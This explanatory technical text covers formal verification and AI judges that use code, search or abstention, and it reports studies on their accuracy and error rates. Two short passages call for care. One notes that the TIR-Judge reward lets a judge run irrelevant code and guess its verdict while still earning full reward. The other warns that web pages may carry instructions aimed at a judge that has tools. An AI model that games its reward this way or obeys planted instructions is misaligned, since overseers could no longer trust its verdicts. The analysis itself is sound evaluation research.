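Even the stronger model sometimes ran the wrong test. It accepted a wave simulation with an extra force that broke a conservation law, because the saved values matched its expected values. Those expected values reflected the faulty program's behaviour, so the comparison couldn't reveal the extra force. Checking whether the wave's total energy stayed constant might have revealed it, since that rule comes from physics rather than from the program.

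### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof can cover every input. Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical statements and their proofs. Its core, a small program called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions and a few basic assumptions. The kernel rejects an invalid step whether a person or a language model wrote it. But Lean lets a writer add assumptions or mark a gap with the word `sorry`, so a builder should have Lean list everything the proof depends on.

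Dafny, another language for checked proofs, is designed for verifying programs. The programmer writes conditions next to the code, and an automatic prover checks that they hold for every permitted input. This prover is much larger than Lean's kernel, so there is more software to trust. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports that people working with language models proved a range of algorithms correct this way, with proofs of up to almost 10,000 lines.

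Edmonds' blossom algorithm finds the largest set of pairs in a network, where each pair joins two connected points and no point is in more than one pair. A complete formal statement of its correctness must include the condition that no larger set exists. Without that condition, a program that returns no pairs would satisfy the statement, and a theorem prover would rightly accept the proof.

Merge sort has the same problem. Each statement in this table is about every possible list, and each leaves room for a function that a reader would not want:

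| Formal statement | An unsuitable function that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order. | One that always returns an empty list |
| The output is in order and contains the same items as the input. | The original `merge_sort`, which reverses equal items |
| The output is in order, contains the same items, and keeps equal items in their original order. | `merge_sort` with only the comparison fixed, which is still quadratic |

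A text could call any of these functions "formally verified", so a checker needs to read the formal statement as well as the verdict. A proof about running time would also need to specify how long each operation takes, including `pop(0)`.

*TrustedCode* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates Python functions into WhyML, a language that an automatic prover can check. The proof applies to the translation, which could differ from the original code. The system succeeded with all the simple functions but found no sound proof for bubble sort, a standard and correct sorting method. A failed proof attempt is therefore a reason to abstain rather than to reject the claim.

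Language models increasingly write the formal statements too, and tests can catch some of their mistakes. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested model-written conditions on what a program should return. Of the conditions by Claude 3.7 that passed the hand-written tests, 9.6% failed additional, automatically generated tests. The hand-written tests had missed these wrong conditions even though they covered every branch of the code.

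Proving that two formal statements are equivalent is much harder. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) proved equivalence for only 31.0% of the model-written statements that had passed every test. Many of the others may also have been right, because the prover often fails on equivalent statements.

Before attempting a proof, a builder can test the formal statement on a small case with a known answer. For the three labelled items, the statement should accept the order "only", "first", "second" and reject "only", "second", "first". A statement about plain integers can't distinguish these orders, because both lists are [1, 2, 2].

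## Whether tools make AI judges more accurate

Tools make an AI judge more accurate when they can settle a question that the judge can't settle by reading, such as how many words a text contains or whether a program works. They make little difference when the judge is nearly always right already. They do harm when the judge picks an unsuitable check, misreads the result, or keeps calling tools and never reaches a verdict. Researchers can overstate the benefit by comparing a judge that has tools with a badly prompted one that doesn't, because a better prompt or extra training can bring much of the same improvement.

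Except where noted, the scores below are agreement in the pairwise format.

### A judge that selects its own tools

Findeis and colleagues added tools to ordinary text-only judges. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model answers fixed questions about each response, such as whether it contains arithmetic that needs careful checking. The answers determine which tools run.
2. The selected tools examine each response. A fact-checker based on SAFE searches the web, a code checker runs programs, and a mathematics checker uses code to test calculations.
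3. The model receives the request, both responses and the tools' conclusions, and picks the better response.
4. If no tool seems useful, the system skips the second and third steps and returns the verdict of the ordinary judge. If a tool seems useful for only one of the two responses, chance decides between the two routes.

Returning to the ordinary judge should stop the tools from interfering when they can't help, such as in a choice between two poems. The fact-checker leaves out SAFE's relevance filter, so it also checks facts that have little to do with the question. The code checker can write and run its own tests, but it passes only its conclusion to the model that gives the verdict, so that model can't tell whether the tests were any good.

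The text-only judges in the comparison differed mainly in their prompts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, has to select the better text. With ArenaHard, a published prompt, the model gets detailed instructions and has to write its own answer first.

| Test | Text-only judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
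| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 88% | 93% |
| Competition programming (APPS) | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |

Results were worse on two other tests. On hard school mathematics, the judges with tools reached only about 56%, and the ArenaHard judge did better without tools. On easy programming tasks, where the GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%, tools lowered agreement by up to nine points.

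On long factual answers, the gain from tools depended almost entirely on how weak the text-only judge was. Tools added 18 points to the simple prompt but only two to ArenaHard, and switching from the simple prompt to ArenaHard added 15 points without any searches. The two scores with tools are almost identical because the system returned to the ordinary judge on only 2.2% of these pairs, and Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool runs for each comparison. The set contains 100 pairs, so the two-point gain over ArenaHard is a difference of two pairs.

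People found this test hard too. Three annotators without special expertise called 18% of the pairs a tie and agreed with the labels on 77% of the rest.

### How the test pairs affected the scores

For the factual test, GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers changed one to three details, such as a name, number or date, in one of them. One answer about the Leaning Tower of Pisa gives "possibly sabotage" as a cause of the lean. The two answers are similar in style, so a judge has to notice the false detail. But false details of this kind suit a tool that checks one fact at a time, and the test contains few of the misleading implications that such a tool would miss.

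The labels are also not fully certain, because the researchers corrected obvious errors in the other answer but others may have remained. A judge that found one of these errors by searching could be marked wrong for it.

The school mathematics problems come from a set called GSM8K. Findeis and colleagues kept the 116 that GPT-4o had failed to solve, and paired each correct answer with GPT-4o's wrong one. GPT-4o then had to choose between the correct answer and its own mistake, so a score near 56% is unsurprising and is weak evidence of its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics. Code can do the arithmetic in a word problem, but the model still has to work out which numbers to combine.

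RewardMATH is a fairer test because its 483 problems were not selected for GPT-4o's failures. Each pair contains a correct solution and a wrong one drawn at random from nine. The tools helped even with the better prompt, although the scores with tools come from a single run.

Two of the 116 GSM8K labels were wrong. On both problems, the judges with tools consistently preferred the correct answer, while the text-only judges did so only sometimes. Correcting the labels would change the scores by less than two points.

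The competition programming pairs have a more serious problem. Each correct program is a solution that came with the task, and each wrong program is a failed attempt by GPT-4, so any preference for GPT-4's style pushes a judge towards the wrong program in every pair. The text-only judges chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured text like their own.

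The first 12 points of the rise from 38% to 72% only bring the judge up to chance, so the other 22 are better evidence that running the code helped. A test in which the same model wrote both programs would show more clearly how much the tool helps. Even with the tool, the judge picked the wrong program in more than a quarter of the pairs.

### When tools lower accuracy

A tool can correct a wrong verdict or spoil a right one. Suppose that a text-only judge is right on a share a of cases. If the tool corrects a share f of its wrong verdicts and spoils a share b of its right ones, the change in accuracy is

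change = (1 − a) × f − a × b

The same tool can help a judge on hard tasks and harm it on easy ones. A hypothetical tool that corrects half of the wrong verdicts and spoils 5% of the right ones would add 17 points to the accuracy of a judge that starts at 60%, but take about three points from one that starts at 97%. If f is the share of wrong verdicts the tool corrects and b is the share of right verdicts it spoils, the tool stops being worthwhile at a starting accuracy of f / (f + b), which is 91% in this example. Agreement on easy programming tasks fell by nine points from 97%, so the tool must have spoiled at least 9% of the right verdicts there. Findeis and colleagues suspect that noise from the code interpreter caused the drop.

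They also tried the system on 1,554 general pairs, mostly chat and safety questions for which the tools were not designed. It returned to the ordinary judge on 73.9% of them, and agreement fell by about two points at most. To find out why it fell at all, they read 30 cases in which the system had used a tool and given the wrong verdict:

- In 9 cases, the system had chosen an unsuitable tool.
- In 18 cases, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.
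- Six cases belong to both groups, so nine of the 30 had other causes.

Sometimes the unsuitable tool was the fact-checker, which ran on a dangerous request that a model should refuse. The judge then chose the more accurate response over the refusal. The facts may well have been right, but accuracy was the wrong criterion for such a request. Findeis and colleagues recommend restricting each tool to a narrow set of cases. Their audit covered only the general pairs, so it doesn't explain the errors on long factual answers, mathematics or competition code.

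Giving GPT-4o search and code execution without the steps around them produced no notable gain on any of four test sets. With the ArenaHard prompt, the model often failed to give its verdict in the required format. A newer model would probably follow the format better, but builders should still count unusable verdicts separately from wrong ones.

### Training a judge to use code

Xu and colleagues trained a judge called TIR-Judge (short for tool-integrated reasoning) to use Python instead of relying on prompts. This is the judge that alternated between reasoning and code to count capital Os in the letter to a friend.

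The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each example and an update makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward for one attempt is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × I)

R_c is 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise. I is 1 if the format and the tool use are both correct, and 0 otherwise. Correct tool use means at most three calls and no code errors. For requests about safety or general helpfulness, the format counts as correct only if the judge used no tools.

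A wrong verdict therefore earns nothing, even if the code is sound. A correct verdict earns 0.1 if the code or format is faulty and 1 if both are sound. This reward doesn't test whether the code had any bearing on the verdict, so a judge could run an irrelevant calculation, guess the better response and still earn 1.

The training data consists of about 26,000 examples. Some have labels from people, and others have answers that software could verify. Xu and colleagues produced two versions of the judge:

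- TIR-Judge-Distill has a teacher. It first learns to imitate about 10,000 successful judgments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could run code, and then goes through reinforcement learning.
- TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher. It starts with reinforcement learning, then makes four attempts at each example. Software keeps a correct attempt with working code, preferring short ones with few tool calls. The original model learns from these attempts and goes through reinforcement learning again.

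Training the 8B version cost about $690 without a teacher and $340 with one. The table compares both versions with models that had the same kind of tool but were not trained to use it.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen3-8B with code | TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | Gemini 2.5 Flash with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 65.5 | 65.7 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
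| IFBench | 61.3 | 52.5 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 60.8 | 54.9 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| RewardBench | 87.0 | 86.2 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 93.4 | 90.1 |
| RM-Bench | 77.9 | 77.3 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| JudgeBench | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 75.4 | 74.6 |

Without training, both models improved on one test and got worse on the other five. Qwen3-8B lost nearly nine points on IFBench, which tests whether responses follow instructions. Only about 5% of its code had syntax errors, so crashes alone are unlikely to explain the loss. More often, the code probably ran but checked the wrong thing, or the model misused the result.

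Gemini's improvement on PPE Correctness came mostly from questions about following instructions, where its accuracy rose from 75% to 84%. Many of these instructions set requirements that a program can check exactly, such as a word count. On RM-Bench's programming questions, however, its accuracy fell from 80% to 69.5%. Xu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's losses to their limit on tool calls, because the model sometimes kept calling the tool and never finished. A builder could reduce such losses by making the model give a verdict once it reaches the limit.

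Both trained judges beat the text-only Qwen3-8B on every test. But training on 26,000 examples could improve a judge even without a tool, so Xu and colleagues also trained a control on the same data with code execution switched off. The judges that could run code did better than the control on reasoning and following instructions, but slightly worse on chat and safety. Running code therefore helped with some tasks, but the ten-point rise on PPE Correctness can't be attributed to the tool alone.

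RRM-32B, a text-only judge, has four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge-Zero and was trained on 16 times as many examples. It scored about the same on PPE Correctness and did better on CodeJudgeBench (76.3) and JudgeBench (76.0). On IFBench it scored 60.8, eight points below TIR-Judge-Zero, which can run code. A larger model and more training can make up for being unable to run code on many reasoning questions, but less so on tasks that require counting.

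A judge whose only tool is running code can't look up facts. RewardBench 2 asks a judge to pick the best of several responses. On its factual questions, TIR-Judge-Zero, which runs code, scored 64.8 and Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7. On mathematics, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 84.1 and Opus scored 74.9. Size probably explains part of the gap on facts, because a small model stores fewer of them. Someone building a judge for factual text should still add a search tool, since better code won't help.

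### How much of the gain comes from the tool

A judge with tools usually also has longer instructions and more steps, which can improve its verdicts even without the tools. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect separately from that of the tools. Its judge checks a solution to a mathematics problem twice, once forwards from the problem to see whether each step follows from the last, and once backwards from the final answer to see whether it meets all the conditions in the problem. Each time, the model lists what to check, works through the list with up to three calls to Python, and gives a verdict.

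For each problem, the judge scored 128 candidate solutions, all by the same model. The table shows how often the solution with the highest score was correct.

| Judge, based on Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, no Python | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| Two structured passes, no Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| Two structured passes with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

On MATH500, Python accounted for 1.6 points of the 6.6-point gain, or eight of the 500 problems. When the judge had only 64 candidates to score, Python added 0.2 points. On Gaokao2023, a set of problems from Chinese university entrance exams, Python accounted for 2.3 points of the 5.5-point gain. Some of the gain without Python probably came from training, because an untrained version of the judge improved on the single reading by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao2023.

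The two passes also took longer, averaging 323 seconds per judgment instead of 119, and used about three times as much text. A builder with a limited budget could first try one structured pass without tools, since a single forward pass took 159 seconds.

The records of tool use suggest that missing calls were a bigger problem than failed ones. The median number of Python calls was one when the final verdict was right and zero when it was wrong, so at least half of the wrong verdicts were reached without any Python calls. Calls succeeded about equally often in both groups, at 88% and 87%. More calls might not have corrected the wrong verdicts, because some mistakes have nothing to do with calculation.

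Zhang and colleagues also tested the judge outside mathematics. On programming tasks, where it could run code, it gave the right verdict 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the original Qwen3-4B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it could search the web and was right 66% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. They didn't test a version without tools in either case, so it's unclear how much the tools contributed.

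The 40% is also a very low starting point, since the verdicts were "true" or "false" and always giving the more common one would have scored at least 50%. Mistral Small, a larger model without search, reached 63% on HotpotQA. With only 150 questions, the remaining three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Comparisons across many judges

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five agentic judges, which it defines as judges that gather evidence or carry out separate checks before deciding, with three text-only judges that had learned to reason before giving a verdict. All the models were small. The survey found that the agentic judges had no uniform advantage, and that the text-only judges matched or slightly beat the best of them on JudgeBench.

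The JudgeBench result seems to come from a copying error. The survey lists TIR-Judge-8B at 66.7, with 71.8 on mathematics and 70.7 on code. In Xu and colleagues' tables, these are the scores of a 4B version that scored each response separately. The 8B judge that the survey used for its other two tests reached 72.0 on JudgeBench, about four points above the best text-only judge in the comparison. With this correction, TIR-Judge leads on all three tests.

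The other four agentic judges still scored below all three text-only judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. One of them, Multi-Agent Verification, divides the judging among several prompts instead of relying on tools. VerifiAgent does use tools. In the survey, it ran on Qwen3-8B and scored 45.5 on JudgeBench, while Xu and colleagues measured 67.5 for Qwen3-8B by itself. The two teams used different prompts, but the 22-point gap is large enough to take seriously. VerifiAgent is designed to check one solution at a time, so its score below 50% may mean that it often returned ties or no usable verdict.

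Themis, one of the earliest judges with tools, scored between 50 and 52 on the three tests. Findeis and colleagues had also failed to get it to do better than guessing on their own data. Themis's code tool needs ready-made tests for each program, which most pairs of responses don't include.

You et al. point out that fixed pairs of responses can't show whether planning, tools or some other part of a judge explains a difference in accuracy. Such pairs are also a poor test of gathering evidence, because many already contain everything the judge needs. Suppose an AI agent reports that it saved a corrected file. A text-only judge can only read the report, while a judge with access to the computer can open the file. Tools should matter most in cases like this, which the usual benchmarks leave out.

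Giving a judge this kind of access is risky because a web page or a response may contain instructions aimed at the judge, and a judge that can run programs could act on them. The survey therefore recommends strict limits on what a judge's tools may do.

### Judging solutions that used tools

Scientific models often call tools in the middle of a solution, for example to compare protein sequences. A judge then has to decide whether the call itself makes sense. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to grade such solutions step by step. This grader reads the code and its recorded output but doesn't run anything.

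They report that general models are much worse at grading steps with tool calls than other steps:

| Grader | F1 on steps without tool calls | F1 on steps with tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Sci-PRM | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The random verdicts make this finding look much weaker. They show a gap of 0.26 between the two kinds of step, almost as large as GPT-5 Mini's 0.30 and larger than Gemini's 0.23. Random verdicts don't depend on what a step contains, so their gap must come from the data. F1 tends to be lower when fewer steps are correct, and fewer of the steps with tool calls are probably correct. All three models still scored well below perfect on steps with tool calls, and the specially trained one barely beat Gemini.

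On questions about molecules and proteins, Zhao and colleagues also compared grading with and without running the code. Qwen3-VL-8B judged 51% of the steps correctly by reading them and 86% after running them, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 81% in one place. Running the code took an average of 283 seconds per item, mostly because outside databases were slow. Sci-PRM reached 76% in under a second.

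Part of the large gain from running the code comes from how the steps were labeled. Software marked a step as wrong whenever its code crashed or ran for more than five minutes, and a grader that runs the same code detects the crash directly. For steps that passed this test, the label depended on whether continuing from the step usually led to the right final answer, so a flawed step could still count as correct if later steps made up for it.

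Because Sci-PRM is fast, builders could use a grader like it to screen large numbers of steps, then run the slower tools on the steps that matter most. But the grader only predicts what a tool would return and can be wrong about any particular call, so it can't replace the tool where a single error would have serious consequences.

Another test asked the graders to tell real scientific papers from invented ones. GPT-5 Mini rejected 87% of the invented papers but recognised only 18% of the real ones. GLM-4.6V recognised 72% of the real papers but rejected only 23% of the invented ones. Overall, Sci-PRM was right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5 Mini. The published rates imply that about 40% of the papers were real, so a grader that rejected every paper would have scored about 60%. Looking up a title or identifier in a catalogue should be far more reliable than recognising it from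 memory.

### Choosing a judge for each request

Different requests need different judges, and a model can also choose the judge. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to select a judge for each request from a growing library. If nothing in the library fits, the system either finds a suitable scoring model online or writes a program that checks the answer. On RewardBench 2, choosing among existing scoring models, without writing any programs, gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 87.4% for combining the models' scores.

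The system tests each new tool before adding it to the library. It checks that a program runs, and that a scoring model's description matches the model's documentation. Neither test shows that the tool gives correct verdicts, so a builder should also run each new tool on a few answers known to be right or wrong.

Feng and colleagues then used the system's scores as rewards for training other models in mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 37.8 to 41.7 with these rewards, and to 39.9 when GPT-5 judged every answer itself. The system also used about 80% fewer GPT-5 tokens, because each program GPT-5 writes can check thousands of answers.

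The difference of about two points is weak evidence that the checks were better, because results from this kind of training vary a good deal. With rewards the researchers designed by hand, including exact matching for mathematics and real tests for code, the same model ended at 33.6, below its starting score. The checking programs also received a reference answer for each question. The other judges in this section did not, which made their task much harder.

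### What changes with stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or old models. Stronger models make fewer mistakes for a tool to correct, at least on reasoning questions. The best judges in the tests by Norman and colleagues scored about 96% on JudgeBench without tools. At that level, a tool that corrects half of the wrong verdicts raises accuracy only if it overturns fewer than about 2% of the right ones. Berman and colleagues saw the same pattern with faulty simulations, where running the programs helped the weakest models most.

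Tools have more room to improve accuracy on factual claims, since even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted many unsupported claims when it had no search tool. But a strong model can still misuse what a tool returns, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the incomplete record of internet standards.

A builder can measure the effect of tools by running the same model on the same labelled cases with and without them. Both versions should have the best available prompt, and a third version should follow the same checking steps with the tools switched off. The builder should then count, for each kind of request, how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. If a tool corrects 30 verdicts about arithmetic but makes 25 correct verdicts about general conversation wrong, the overall gain is only five, but restricting the tool to arithmetic would keep all 30 corrections.

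## Deciding when to search and when to withhold a verdict

Suppose that a text contains 1,000 claims, of which 40 are false. A check catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly rejects only 5% of the true ones, yet most of the claims it rejects are true:

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Accepted | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

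False alarms outnumber real errors because the text has 24 times as many true claims as false ones. The share of rejected claims that are really false is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all claims that are false, d is the share of false claims that the check catches, and f is the share of true claims that it rejects. Here the result is 43%. If 400 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same check would reject 360 false claims and 30 true ones, and 92% of its rejections would be right. Statisticians call it the base-rate fallacy when someone ignores this dependence, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures the damage in a dataset built with an automatic detector.

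When errors are rare, most of the claims a checker flags can be false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that look for bad references in papers. If 2% of references are bad, only 4% of the references GPT-5.1 flags are actually bad. At that rate, even the best tool in the test raises four or five false alarms for each bad reference it catches.

### Correcting or reviewing flagged claims

Software that rewrites every flagged claim could make the text worse. If it repaired all 36 flagged false claims in the example but made all 48 flagged true ones false, the text would have 52 errors instead of 40. A careful corrector would leave many of the true claims intact. One that repairs 80% of the flagged false claims improves the text only if it makes fewer than 60% of the flagged true ones false.

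The same check can still save a reviewer most of the work. At five minutes per claim, a reviewer can read the 84 flagged claims in seven hours and find 36 of the 40 errors. Finding the other four would mean reading the 916 accepted claims, which would take another 76 hours.

A high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a method that caught over 99% of unsupported citations but also rejected nearly half of the supported ones. At those rates, if 40 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a reviewer would have to read roughly 500 claims to find them.

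If the reviewer has little time, the check can rank claims by how suspicious they are. *PremiseCheck* (2026) does this for comments in peer reviews, where 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. Reading the three comments it ranked most suspicious on each paper would reveal an error in 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% using GPT-5.5's ranking.

Repeated flags can also help rank flagged items by how likely they are to be real errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 606 flags on answers about heart disease. They found 284 real errors and 235 mistakes by the checker; the rest came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. Items flagged in all four versions of the answering system were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged in only one.

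A builder needs to measure these rates on the kind of text the check will handle. *To Err Is Human* (2025) shows one way to do this for a tool that finds mistakes in AI research papers. Reviewers read all 316 of the tool's flags in 60 papers to see how many were right. They also planted errors in other papers to see how many the tool would catch. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the second test could overstate the share of errors the tool catches.

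### A judge that can search or abstain

A judge doesn't have to give a verdict on every case. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a procedure that searches only when the judge is unsure:

1. The judge reads a question and an answer, and decides from memory whether the answer is correct. If its uncertainty is no higher than a threshold t₁, this verdict stands.
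2. Otherwise, software searches the web for the original question and gives the judge the top three results. The judge decides again. If its uncertainty is now no higher than a second threshold, t₂, the new verdict stands.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and leaves the case to a person.

The uncertainty comes from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the words "True" and "False" when it writes its verdict. If p is the probability of "True", the uncertainty is

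U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is close to 0 when the judge strongly favours one verdict and highest when p is 50%. The formula requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

In one case, the judge Qwen3-14B checked the answer "Chad" to a question about which North African country has a plain green flag. Without search results, it accepted the answer and wrote that Chad's flag is solid green. After reading search results about Libya's former flag, it correctly rejected the answer. If its initial uncertainty had been below t₁, there would have been no search and the mistake would have stood. The thresholds therefore have to reflect how often the judge is wrong at each level of uncertainty.

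### Setting the thresholds

Setting the thresholds requires a set of cases with reference labels. The judge judges every case twice, once from memory and once after a search. For any pair of thresholds, software can then count how many verdicts the procedure would accept (m) and how many of those are wrong (w).

The observed error rate, w/m, may be low by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the error rate r that solves

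Σ C(m, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)^(m − i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, …, w

The left side is the chance of seeing w or fewer errors among m verdicts if the true error rate is r. If the true error rate were higher than r, we would see w or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

If none of the accepted verdicts is wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − r)^m = 0.05. A judge with a true error rate of 5% has a 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.85% chance of getting 59 verdicts right in a row. Because this is below 5%, 59 accepted verdicts without an error support an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence, while 58 fall just short. Each observed error raises the number needed:

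| Errors among accepted verdicts | Verdicts needed for a 5% target | Verdicts needed for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 3 | 153 | 76 |

The upper bound can be high even when a small test finds no harm. In an experiment in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), automatic checking changed no correct answers to wrong ones in 64 cases, which gives an upper bound of 4.6%. At that rate, checking would make 46 answers in 1,000 wrong, more than the 40 errors in the opening example.

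Many pairs of thresholds may meet the target. Badshah and colleagues choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts.

### How many cases the judge settled

The tests used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA and HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B answered them, and four small judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters assessed the answers. The thresholds were set on half of the cases and tested on the other half, and the results were averaged over 100 random splits.

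The table shows the results when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. Coverage is the share of cases in which the judge gave a verdict instead of abstaining.

| Question set | Coverage from memory only, 20% target | Coverage with search, 20% target | Error rate with search, 20% target | Coverage with search, 10% target | Coverage with search, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 63% | 12% |
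| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 87% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 4% | 0% |

The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. But a 20% target allows one in five accepted verdicts to be wrong. With a 5% target, the judges settled at most 21% of cases in any combination, so people would have had to handle at least 79%. Stronger judges would probably settle more cases.

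With search, this judge was right on 84% of TriviaQA cases and 88% of PopQA cases, so accepting every verdict already met the 20% error target. Full coverage on these two datasets therefore doesn't show that the thresholds were working well.

The search results also account for less of the gain than the table suggests. In a control, the judge received the second step's prompt without search results. At the 20% target, coverage on HotpotQA rose from 5% to 57% in the control, compared with 74% when real search results were included. About three quarters of the gain therefore came without web evidence, perhaps because the second prompt made the judge's uncertainty more informative. Badshah and colleagues attribute the gain to the evidence, but the control suggests that a builder should try a better prompt before paying for searches.

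The share of cases settled without a search varied widely. On TriviaQA at the 20% target, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of cases from memory and Qwen3-4B settled 9%. On NQ-Open and HotpotQA, all four judges relied mostly on search. Qwen3-14B could have settled more than 80% of the TriviaQA cases from memory within the same target, but the procedure chose thresholds for coverage, regardless of how many searches they required. A builder who pays for each search could instead choose the threshold pair that requires the fewest searches while still giving enough coverage.

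### What the guarantee depends on

The 95% confidence applies to thresholds chosen before looking at the labelled cases. Badshah and colleagues tried every pair of thresholds. With 1,000 labelled cases there can be up to a million pairs, so some may pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the permitted 5% chance of a lucky pass by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, a target error rate of 5% would require 328 accepted verdicts without an error instead of 59.

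At the 20% target, the correction cut coverage from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, but hardly changed it on the other two sets. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases. Badshah and colleagues use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results, since the observed error rates stayed below the targets. However, those rates are averages over 100 splits, and an average of 18% doesn't show how many splits exceeded 20%. That number matters because a builder sets the thresholds only once.

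*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses one half of the labelled cases to propose a list of thresholds and the other half to test them, from the strictest to the most permissive, stopping at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one on the list passes by luck, so the confidence level needs no correction for testing several thresholds. However, the strictest threshold may accept too few cases to pass, which ends the testing even if later thresholds would have passed. This happened in one of the paper's six main runs.

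The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Saeed and colleagues tested this with typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. They set thresholds to keep the error rate within 10% at 90% confidence, then changed the task, the mix of correct answers or the list of options. Their full method exceeded 10% in 4 of 27 tests with a small model and 6 of 27 with a larger one. A simpler method, which used only the probability of the top answer, exceeded it in 15 tests with the small model and 5 with the larger one. On two unfamiliar sorting tasks, the small model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no threshold can make it reliable on those tasks without rejecting nearly everything.

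A test set can mislead a builder just by having a different share of false claims from the real text. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that researchers often study a judge's errors on labelled sets whose mix of cases differs from that in actual use. In the opening example, 92% of rejections would be right on a test set with 40% false claims, but only 43% would be right on the real text.

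Search results also change over time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their TriviaQA and HotpotQA searches about three months later and found that many of the top three pages were different. The original thresholds still kept the average error rate below the target, and coverage changed by no more than six points. These questions are mostly about settled facts, so the result may not hold for questions about news.

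The guarantee only limits disagreement with the labels, so wrong labels weaken it. Most of the labels here came from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference. When the labels came from exact matching instead, Qwen3-14B's coverage on NQ-Open at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero, although the judge was the same. Human labels can also be wrong. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that a numerical check flagged 41 formal mathematical statements labelled "correct" in one dataset, and that all 41 had real defects.

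A useless judge can have a low overall error rate, just as it can have high agreement. In the opening example, accepting all 1,000 claims would meet a 5% error target, while the check that found 36 errors would miss it, with 5.2% of its verdicts wrong. A builder should therefore set separate error targets for accepting and rejecting a claim.

### When a search helps

Wu and colleagues tested how well models choose when to use web search or a calculator. In the main search test, seven models each described 500 people, products and other subjects taken from real conversations. Each model did this once without search, once with search required, and once with search optional. GPT-4o then split the descriptions into claims and checked them on the web.

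For GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the 350 descriptions that had scored 90% or less without it, but it worsened 32% of the good ones. For example, when asked about "Sky Blue" without search, the model described the colour and all its claims were correct. The search returned pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, so the model wrote about the club instead, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

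The table gives the average share of correct claims for three of the models. The last column uses the better of the two descriptions for each subject, one with search and one without.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 76% | 72% (searched 30% of the time) | 81% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 70% | 83% | 70% (never searched) | 88% |
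| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 86% | 85% (searched 32% of the time) | 94% |

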